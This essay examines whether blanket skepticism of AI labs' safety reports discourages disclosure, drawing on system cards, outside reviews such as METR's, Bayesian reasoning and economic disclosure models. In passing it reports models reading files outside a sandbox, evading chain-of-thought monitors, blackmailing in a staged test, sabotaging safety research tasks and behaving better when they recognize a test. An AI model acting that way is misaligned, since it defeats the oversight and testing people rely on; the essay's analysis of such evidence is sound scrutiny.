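# Does blanket skepticism of AI developers' safety claims discourage disclosure?

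## The charge that distrust makes developers say less

Most of what the public knows about the safety of advanced AI models comes from the companies that develop them. The same company trains the model, tests it, interprets the results and publishes the report. Many readers are wary of these reports for that reason, and some distrust every safety claim a developer makes, whatever evidence comes with it. Critics of this blanket skepticism argue that it is self-defeating. If readers disbelieve good news and punish bad news, a developer does best to publish less of both, and the public ends up knowing less about AI risk than it would if it were more trusting.

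### What developers publish, and for whom

The main document is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, distinguishes system cards from model cards. A model card gives one model's intended uses, performance and training data, while a system card covers a whole system, often several models working together on one task. Labs no longer keep to this distinction. Google publishes model cards, OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, and all three use them to report safety tests.

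Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It begins with whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, then covers hacking, harmful requests, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and the model's own welfare. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, each covering all of its models. Incidents may appear in either kind of document. The system card describes one in which an outside testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed test environment) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

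Developers usually publish good and bad news together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the release of GPT-6 Astra, makes seven points, most of them favorable. In the fifth, OpenAI admits that the model has become harder to monitor. It is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes succeeded when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI also revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

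Few people read such documents in full. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Sharon Goldman, Fortune, 2025) quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that the people who need the information are those like him, who try to keep track of the technology so that it does not cause major unintended harm. He called them "a minority in the world". Many others rely on the contents indirectly. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that biosecurity experts and officials need early warning of dangerous abilities so that they can prepare defenses, and that outside experts can catch testing mistakes that a well-meaning company has missed. Insurers, investors and business customers want to know whether the safeguards a company has promised exist.

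### Why outsiders can check little of it

A claim is verifiable if someone outside the company can check it, and much of a system card is not verifiable. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that it ran the majority of the evaluations in-house, and outside testers rarely have full control over their work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Public documents seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues consider some of this secrecy legitimate, because safety and security details can be confidential for good reason, but it still keeps readers from checking the claims.

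Outsiders cannot always reproduce the results that developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in which the Norwegian research institute Simula compared one of Anthropic's earlier cards with cards from OpenAI and Google, concluded that this was true of several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal test software, some on very large computing budgets, and some on settings that paying customers cannot select. The analysts also objected that Anthropic put a reassuring headline above its finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. They found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about comparisons with competitors.

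Safeguards can interfere with testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when several independent organizations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5, it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, so the testers could not easily tell which model they were measuring.

One rough count of how much a reader can verify comes from Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, which graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, an academic benchmarking project. Only 26.3 percent of the safety claims were well supported, against 38.1 percent of all claims, and 28.1 percent of the safety claims had no substantiation. An unsubstantiated claim may still be true, and these are mostly not the long cards of the leading labs. But a long card can have the same problem. The commentator nostalgebraist went through a 120-page card full of statistics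 and could defend its conclusions only by supposing that the company "might have had other reasons for thinking so".

### The charge in steps

The argument against blanket skepticism starts from this situation, in which readers must mostly take a developer's word or leave it.

1. Readers disbelieve a favorable safety report, so a developer gains little by publishing one.
2. Readers believe an unfavorable report, and the developer pays for it in bad press, lost customers, lawsuits or investigations.
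3. Readers pay little attention to a report that never appeared, so silence costs the developer little.
4. A developer that compares these outcomes publishes less.

Steps 1 and 2 are in tension, because someone who distrusted everything a developer published would disregard the bad news too. The charge applies to readers who disbelieve the favorable results in a system card but believe the unfavorable ones. This is coherent, since a company has a plain motive to exaggerate its successes and much less motive to invent failures, but it means a developer can get no credit for good results and still be blamed for bad ones.

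In May 2025, after alarmed headlines about Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a staged test, Goldman asked whether "the inevitable backlash" would discourage other companies from being as open. She thought it likely would. As signs that companies were already becoming less open, she mentioned that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card. The backlash cannot have caused either episode, because both came before it. They are better evidence for step 3, that a lab could delay or skip a card and face only some criticism. But Goldman also expected that hiding test results would breed mistrust and slow the adoption of AI in the long run.

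The policy researcher David Manheim made the point with a comparison, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the same month in *Claude 4 You*. If only one car company publicly tracked how many people its cars killed or injured, Manheim wrote, it "would look monstrously unsafe", yet it would have the clearest incentive to bring the number down. If the company stopped publishing the figure, the public would lose that information and the company would lose a reason to improve. The comparison works only if buyers treat the other companies' missing figures as zeros. Buyers of real cars don't have to, because police forces and insurers count road deaths themselves, whereas most of the corresponding counts for AI are kept by the labs.

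Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with the first step, that the public is distrustful. Fortune (2026) reported a post in which he called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that extends to companies, governments and the technology industry and that no marketing campaign will undo. Amodei has an interest in the matter, but if he is right that the distrust is general and decades old, a few critics softening their tone toward AI labs will not change much.

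OpenAI's admission about monitoring is a small example of step 2. A day after OpenAI published it, The Next Web ran *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), adding in the headline that the model "admits it is better at hiding". A headline is a mild penalty, and this one put the good results first.

The evidence on step 3 is mixed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, models and impact. Five of the largest, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. The researchers guess that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. If they are right, disclosing very little hurts a company, but disclosing more than a moderate amount doesn't help it. But scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95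 for IBM, and the researchers interpreted this spread as evidence that openness depends mostly on the priority a company gives it, and less on industry-wide pressures. That counts against any version of the charge in which public distrust affects all developers the same way. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may reward disclosure more than the general public does.

The average score also fell, from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which looks like the retreat that step 4 predicts. New scoring criteria and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but most previously scored companies also lost points, including Meta (29) and OpenAI (14), and some had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. The index does not establish why. Fear of bad publicity is one possible reason. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists it among the reasons a lab might keep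 safety work internal, along with lack of time, worry about spreading dangerous information, and the risk of contaminating future training data.

### The complaint about fairness

Some critics of blanket skepticism object more to its unfairness than to its effect on incentives. Mowshowitz complained that people attacked Anthropic over behavior that its own testers had looked for and that it had reported, while rival models that behaved in much the same way drew little anger. One programmer needed 15 minutes to get OpenAI's o4-mini to show the behavior that had caused the most outrage, and then got xAI's Grok 3 mini to do the same. Blanket skepticism treats a company that tests hard and reports frankly like one that does neither.

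This complaint is independent of the four steps. It could be sound even if distrust never changed what developers published, and the four steps could describe developers' behavior correctly even if all of them deserved the distrust. The complaint is also weaker when claims are hard to check. An honest developer can fairly object to a reader who ignores good evidence, but has less reason to object to one who cannot tell honest developers from the others. Readers can also be fair to a developer and still criticize it. In the same post, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for loosening one of its security requirements nine days before the requirement took effect.

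### Discount, penalty and the reading of silence

"Skepticism" can refer to three different things a reader does. A reader can discount a claim, giving it less weight because of who makes it. A reader can penalize disclosure, leaving a developer worse off because it published something. A reader can also draw a conclusion from a developer's silence, which penalizes silence when the reader acts on that conclusion.

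Suppose a lab called Alder reports that its new model refused 98 percent of requests for help with hacking but once deleted an employee's files without permission. A rival lab, Birch, publishes nothing. Three hospitals are choosing between them.

- The first buyer assumes that the true refusal rate is nearer 90 percent, because Alder picked the test. She does not hold the deleted files against Alder, and she thinks nothing of Birch's silence. She has applied a discount only.
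- The second believes every word of Alder's report and strikes Alder off his list because of the files. He would say that he is reacting to the files and not to the report. But Alder would have kept the sale by leaving that sentence out, so for Alder it is a penalty on disclosure.
- The third believes Alder and forgives it, and decides that Birch must be hiding something worse. She has only read the silence.

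A little algebra shows how these bear on a developer's choice. Let *B* be what a report would earn the developer if readers believed all of its good news, *d* the share of that value left after the discount, *P* the penalty on disclosure and *S* the penalty on silence. Publishing beats silence when

*dB* + *S* > *P*.

The charge is that blanket skepticism makes *d* and *S* small and *P* large. Suppose *B* is 10, *P* is 4, and there is no penalty for silence. A lab whose readers credit half of its good news publishes, since 5 is more than 4. If they credit only a fifth, it keeps quiet, since 2 is less than 4. So a heavy discount can be enough to keep a lab quiet without any extra punishment. But if the penalty for silence is above 2, the second lab publishes as well, and if it is above 4, a lab publishes even when nobody believes its good news. A reader can lower *d* without raising *P* or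 lowering *S*.

Defenders of skepticism have two main replies. First, they say it is rational to discount a claim when the speaker has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues hold that outsiders are "right to be skeptical" of companies that assess themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries. Second, they say the law should compel disclosure so that it doesn't depend on trust. Anthropic lent this view some support when it endorsed SB 53, California's disclosure law, arguing that without it labs could face growing incentives to disclose less in order to compete.

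## How far a reader should discount a developer's report

Defenders of skepticism hold that readers should discount an interested party's claims. For a safety report, the size of the discount should depend on how much more likely the developer was to publish that report if its model is safe than if it is unsafe. When the two likelihoods are close, even a long report gives a reader almost no evidence about whether the model is safe.

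### The odds that a model is safe

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report if safe) / P(report if unsafe).

P(report if safe) is the probability that the developer would publish such a report about a safe model, and P(report if unsafe) is the probability that it would publish one about an unsafe model. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

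In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a new model is safe, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The developer then publishes a favorable report. Because the developer chose the tests and wrote up the results itself, the reader guesses that it would publish such a report 95 percent of the time for a safe model and 60 percent of the time for an unsafe one. A favorable report is therefore about 1.6 times as likely if the model is safe, and multiplying the odds by that ratio raises the reader's estimate to about 70 percent. If outsiders had checked the report so well that an unsafe model would get a favorable one only 10 percent of the time, the ratio would be 9.5 and the estimate would rise to about 93 percent.

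| Report (all figures invented) | Favorable if safe | Favorable if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Reader who weighs evidence | Blanket skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 70% | 60% |
| Partly checked | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 83% | 60% |
| Thoroughly checked | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 93% | 60% |

The blanket skeptic uses a ratio of 1 in every row, so stays at 60 percent. A developer that allows a thorough check gains 23 percentage points with the reader who weighs evidence and none with the blanket skeptic.

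A reader who lets a developer's bad news lower her estimate of the probability that its model is safe has to let good news raise it, at least a little. Suppose that every report is either favorable or unfavorable. On the same figures, the developer in the top row publishes an unfavorable report 5 percent of the time if its model is safe and 40 percent of the time if it is not, so an unfavorable report lowers the reader's estimate to about 16 percent. If a favorable report did not raise her estimate, she would expect, before opening any report, to end up more pessimistic than she already is. She can still consistently discount the developer's good news steeply while believing its bad news.

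A reader can also remain doubtful after a strong report without being a blanket skeptic. If she started at 5 percent, the thoroughly checked report would raise her estimate to only 33 percent. She disagrees with the developer about the starting point, but she still changed her estimate substantially in response to the report.

### Why an unsafe model can get a good report

Most of the disagreement is about the 60 percent in the top row, the chance that an unsafe model gets a favorable report anyway. This number depends on the quality of the developer's tests as well as the developer's honesty, so an honest developer with weak tests would have a high number too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of testing advanced models as not fully mature, and notes that people often discover unexpected abilities only after release. Participants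 in one large competition found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products already in use.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked for such weaknesses in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. They compared the chemical and biological tests in each with STREAM, a checklist of what outside experts need to know to judge a test. None of the three developers had specified what result would prove its conclusion wrong. This matters a great deal for the likelihood ratio, because a developer that hasn't said which scores would count as dangerous can call the model safe after almost any score, and a reader has to assume that an unsafe model might have received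 the same verdict.

Small choices in a test's design can have large effects on the results. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test that involves picking one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as an older model, o1. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version that requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier version may have been too easy to show the improvement. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier version for that reason, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

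Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added the human scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equaled them on the other three. The human scores on one test came from a harder version, so the comparison is rough. But a reader could not have told from the original report that the model was close to expert level.

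### When an admission deserves more weight

In the invented example, good news from the unchecked developer multiplies the odds of safety by 1.6, while bad news divides them by 8, because a company has a stronger motive to exaggerate successes than to invent failures. For the same reason, an admission against interest, a statement that harms whoever makes it, normally carries more weight than a reassurance.

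An admission can also make the rest of a report more believable. Zvi Mowshowitz began as a skeptic of Anthropic's periodic risk reports. His *Anthropic Risk Report*, about the 186-page edition of August 2026, thanked the company for alarming information that it did not have to disclose, and called the report "a moderately positive update overall". Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to choose to reveal them all. His judgment was conditional, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The condition matters because a company could confess to small faults in order to be believed about large ones. Mowshowitz also trusted the company's candor more than its reasoning, and rejected several of its arguments, including the claim that its list of eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe was complete enough to rely on.

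Some readers give alarming findings no extra weight because they regard them as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes this common suspicion to companies warning of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, which critics see as either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. Some critics also described an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as publicity. If alarm does help sell AI, a developer might publish an alarming report even about a harmless model, so such a report would be weak evidence of danger.

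Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that such theories are clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the leaders who now give these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but it doesn't refute Serazio, because a sincere warning can still help to sell a product. It also doesn't settle how much weight to give a warning about a particular model. Axios points out that the labs use new models weeks before the public does, so they may be warning about progress that outsiders cannot see. That is a reason to listen to them, but it also means that outsiders cannot check their warnings.

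The theory that developers publish alarming findings as advertising is plausible when the finding is that a model is too powerful, but much less so when it is that a model is unreliable or that the developer's own safeguards failed. A warning that a model can find security holes that human experts missed also describes a product that many companies would pay for. OpenAI in effect admitted that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evades the company's monitoring, an admission that gives a hospital or a bank no reason to buy the model.

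### Do the tests support the conclusions?

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, reviewed the test results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the results showed that their models lacked certain dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said the same of the less capable of its two new models. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support those claims. The scores often looked high, and the companies usually did not explain why they thought such scores indicated safety.

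OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model equaled or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, but OpenAI did not explain how it had concluded that o3 could not yet give novices that help. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for bioweapons but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant. Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind's hacking tests because the scores were low enough to suggest that the model was not dangerous, although the company had not said what score would have changed its conclusion.

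Stein-Perlman also complained that the companies did not try hard enough to bring out what their models could do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. When Google DeepMind recalculated its model's score on a test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta's model was not dangerous at hacking, so Meta had reached a correct conclusion by a bad argument. A reader would have been right to discount Meta's evidence heavily, but could still have been wrong to think the model dangerous.

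Later that year the companies changed their argument. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons, but said that safeguards would prevent it. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters for dangerous answers were robust. Google DeepMind had given almost no information about its filters, and Stein-Perlman found xAI's claims dubious. Stein-Perlman criticized the whole industry but applied a different discount to each company, and sometimes to different claims by the same company. For instance, Stein-Perlman found Anthropic's evidence on filters fairly convincing but questioned an exception in its security standard for insiders with access to the model.

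### The exchange over the Claude 4 system card

The 120-page document that nostalgebraist found so hard to defend was Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The criticism was mainly about its alignment assessment, which examined whether the model had harmful or deceptive tendencies. As nostalgebraist understood the process, Anthropic tested many versions of the model during training, used the results to guide further training, and stopped when enough of the tests came out well. Any model released this way will pass most of the tests, because training continues until it does. A model that had learned to behave well only in situations like the tests would pass, and so would a deceptive model that could tell when it was being tested. So nostalgebraist kept wondering whether Anthropic would have seen the same results if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. In Bayes' rule, this is a question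 about P(report if unsafe).

Two of the card's co-authors replied. One wrote that the assessment was never meant as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The co-author thought a safety case for Claude Opus 4 would have to rest mainly on the model's limited abilities, because the card showed that the model was not aligned well enough for a case based mostly on alignment. The co-author had felt nervous while writing the assessment and wanted readers to see enough to decide whether they should be nervous too.

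The co-authors also disputed nostalgebraist's account of the process. One said that much of the assessment was a search for new ways to make the model misbehave, rather than a fixed list of tests. Anthropic had reported the blackmail behavior without training specifically against it, because its researchers did not understand the cause and thought a narrow patch would be unacceptable. The other co-author argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage of its development, and that Anthropic had watched earlier versions for this. One conceded that searching for new failures does not remove the problem, since a company can also keep training until its searches find nothing. The other conceded that the work could be much more rigorous.

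The reply convincingly explains what the assessment was for. If Anthropic was not offering it as proof of safety, it is unfair to discount it for failing to be proof. It was closer to a long admission against interest, and it deserves the weight we give such admissions. But someone who wants to know whether the model is safe then has to turn to the capability tests, which Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had explained badly.

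One co-author suggested that neutral experts might one day read the company's internal examples and say whether they agreed with its conclusions. Something similar happened within months. Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and gave drafts to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, for outside review (METR, 2025). The reviewers saw an unredacted version of the report and, according to the full text of METR's review, unredacted sample data from the Claude 4 alignment assessments.

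### Whether the reports improved in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was publishing explicit arguments for its conclusions and inviting METR to criticize some of them, which made the weak points easier to find. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR found the evidence generally clear, but thought several supporting claims were weak. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have behaved better after recognizing that it was in a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

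METR was harsher about another Anthropic report, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the model scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so employees who put the chance at 1 percent and at 45 percent would have given the same answer. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although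 one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the model's record since release. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR discounted the report in the right way, giving it little weight but still accepting its conclusion because it had better evidence from elsewhere.

METR's reviews need some discount too. METR takes no payment for this work, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review of its research-automation argument, so a reader might wonder what METR would have been unable to publish. Such a critical review came out anyway, which suggests that Anthropic did not use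 its veto to protect itself, at least in this case. METR wants to limit the company's control in future to removing sensitive details.

The rest of the industry has improved less. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and four other companies an F. The panel found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some outside testers were paid by the companies they tested. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) had made much the same complaint about independence the previous December. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades may lean harsh, but its method is generous in one respect, because it cannot verify what the companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

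The gap that Stein-Perlman described in 2025 had not closed in 2026. The best reports now contain arguments that outsiders can examine in detail, which is an improvement, but in at least one important case the published evidence was still too weak to support the conclusion.

### Is the discount unfair to an honest developer?

The complaint about fairness is correct but incomplete. Readers who cannot tell an honest developer from the others judge it by other companies' incentives, just as an insurer that cannot tell careful teenagers from reckless ones charges a careful 18-year-old a high price for car insurance. But many insurers will lower the price if the driver installs a device that records speed and braking, so a careful driver can stop paying for the reckless ones. An insurer that charged the same whatever the device recorded would treat the careful driver unfairly and give drivers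 no reason to install one.

A reader who discounts a report less as the evidence improves acts like the first insurer, while a blanket skeptic acts like the second. In the invented example, the honest developer can move from 70 percent to 93 percent by letting outsiders check its work, but a dishonest one with an unsafe model would probably fail the check. With a blanket skeptic, both stay at 60 percent, so the honest developer loses its advantage and has less reason to publish.

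Readers can find real differences between developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Even the best score is low, so it would be reasonable to discount all 12 heavily, though not equally. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The amount of safety coverage in a model card depended on who had made the model and was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded it. They measured coverage by counting keywords, which is crude, but the result suggests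 that users of these models do little to reward good documentation.

The way out is harder to use in practice than in the example. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside testers often get limited access, little information and not much time. They propose three levels of access, ranging from only sending the model questions and reading its answers, with minimal information about how it works, to examining its inner workings with comprehensive information about it. A developer that grants only the lowest level cannot fairly complain if readers treat its report as partly checked. But a developer that grants the highest still depends on testing methods that may miss a dangerous ability. Even a perfectly open company may therefore be unable to earn the 9.5 in the table, and its complaint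 about unfairness has some force. However, the problem is the state of the science, and readers would not be treating the developer fairly either if they pretended that the tests were better than they are.

Companies pay some testers and can veto some reviews, which is a good reason to use a ratio closer to 2 than to 9.5. A ratio of exactly 1, which would support blanket skepticism, is right only if an unsafe model would pass the check as often as a safe one. At least some checkers do find faults and publish them, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic.

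Blanket skepticism is easier to defend as a way to save time. Most people cannot read a 186-page report every few months, and a single rule for all companies may serve them better than being taken in by the most polished document. But they can rely on people who do read the reports. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* urges the AI safety community to make a habit of reading such reports and saying whether they agree with the arguments, while holding developers to high standards. A hospital choosing between two models can read METR's summary in a few minutes, and discount that a little too, instead of working through the survey of Anthropic's staff.

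## Why distrust of silence can force disclosure

Developers often publish nothing about a model, or leave one bad result out of a long report, and readers have to decide what to infer from the gap. Two economics papers from 1981 showed that silence can do a company great harm. If readers assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out, almost every company does better by publishing, even when its results are poor. Economists call this unraveling, because companies leave the silent group step by step, starting with those that have the best results. The charge that skeptics discourage disclosure depends on most readers inferring nothing from an omission, so that silence does a developer little harm.

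### The argument from 1981

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He cannot lie, but he can be vague. If he promises on the label that the box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who understands this does best to print the true number. The result holds even if the seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, and so has a strong incentive to mislead.

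In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved much the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer ends up adopting a strategy of "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds a fact only if it is very unfavorable, so the salesman discloses everything. But the buyer is skeptical only about what the salesman leaves out, and believes whatever he proves.

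The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose that models come in five equally common safety grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each lab knows its model's grade and can prove it, free of charge, by publishing. It cannot fake a grade, but it can stay silent, and it wants readers to think as highly of its model as possible.

1. At first, readers assume that a silent lab is average, which means a 3. Labs with a 4 or a 5 can do better than that, so they publish.
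2. Only labs with a 1, 2 or 3 are still silent, and their average is 2. Once readers realize this, a lab with a 3 does better by publishing.
3. The silent labs now have a 1 or a 2, which averages 1.5, so a lab with a 2 publishes as well.
4. Only labs with a 1 remain silent. Readers know what their silence means, so it no longer hides anything.

The lab with a 2 published its embarrassing result because readers would have thought even less of the lab if it had stayed silent. No law required it to publish, and it had no wish to be open.

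### Adding a discount to the example

Critics of skepticism worry about readers who disbelieve good news. Suppose readers count only half of the amount by which a grade exceeds 3, perhaps because they doubt that the tests measure safety well. A proven 5 then counts as a 4, and a proven 4 as a 3.5. Suppose also that publishing costs a lab the equivalent of 0.7 of a grade in staff time and other expenses. The table shows what each lab has left after that cost.

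| Model's grade | Value of publishing, no discount | Value of publishing, with discount |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A lab publishes if its figure in the table is higher than the grade that readers give to silent labs.

If readers never consider why a lab is silent and always rate a silent lab 3, labs with a 4 or a 5 publish when there is no discount. With the discount, a lab with a 4 would be rated only 2.8 if it published, so it stays silent and only labs with a 5 publish. The critics are right about readers like these, whose distrust deprives them of a true report about a fairly safe model.

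The result is different when readers work out which labs are silent. Without a discount, their estimate of a silent lab falls from 3 to 2 and then to 1.5, as before. It stops there because a lab with a 2 would get only 1.3 by publishing, so only labs with a 3, 4 or 5 publish. With the discount, only labs with a 5 publish at first. The remaining silent labs then average 2.5, so labs with a 4 publish too, because they can get 2.8 by doing so. The average drops to 2, labs with a 3 follow, and the estimate again stops at 1.5. The discount adds one round to the process but doesn't change which labs publish.

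So the same discount leads a lab to stay silent in one case and has no effect in the other, only because readers interpret silence differently. Anyone who accuses skeptics of discouraging disclosure has to show both that skeptics discount reports and that they, or the readers they influence, judge silent companies leniently.

A much heavier discount can do more damage. If readers credited less than 35 percent of the distance above 3, even a lab with a 5 would end up below the 3 it would get by staying silent, so no lab would want to publish first. With every lab silent, the silent labs would be average, and readers would have no reason to lower their estimate of them. But if readers already believed that silent labs were 1s and 2s, labs with a 3, 4 or 5 would all publish even with no credit for grades above 3, because each would get 2.3 instead of 1.5. These readers are somewhat inconsistent,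 since publishing must be good news if silence is bad news, but people can easily think this way. Blanket skepticism may therefore do more to prevent a custom of disclosure from starting than to end an established one. The largest AI developers already have this custom, which is why Goldman noticed when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

Milgrom's model also has an outcome in which nobody discloses anything useful. The buyer ignores every report, the salesman makes only uninformative ones, and neither can gain by changing alone. Milgrom dismissed this outcome as unnatural because he thought it unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise information about a purchase, but a blanket skeptic of AI developers' safety claims ignores precise information in the same way.

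### When nobody can check the claim

In Grossman's example, the buyer can check the seller's claim by counting the apples. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of cheap talk, in which the speaker can say anything without penalty. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, point out that firms can lie about what they know in standard cheap-talk models but not in models of verifiable disclosure. If labs in the five-grade example could print any grade they liked, they would all print 5, and readers would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that some information can still get through when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing, but this helps little when a company wants to look safe whatever the truth is.

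Grossman used doctors to illustrate the difference between claims that people can check and claims they can't. A patient can check which medical school a doctor attended and how many malpractice suits he faces, but not his claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because nobody has defined "best". Similarly, outsiders can check a model's score on a public test that anyone can rerun, but not a developer's statement that its model is safe. Many claims in a system card fall in between, because they give exact figures from tests that outsiders can't repeat.

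This is the condition that fails most often in AI. Pressure from readers can make a lab publish a system card, but the card won't be informative if a lab with a weak model can write one that looks just as good.

Grossman suggested warranties as a substitute when quality is too expensive to check. The buyer may still be able to see whether the product breaks, and can be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A lab could similarly promise to compensate customers whose files its model deletes. This approach fails for the worst risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

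A company can also mislead readers using only true, checkable claims. Milgrom's main result assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a system card can do. He also considered a salesman who has many facts about his product and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favorable facts, so a sensible buyer assumes that no omitted fact is better than the worst one reported, but still doesn't learn what the omitted facts are.

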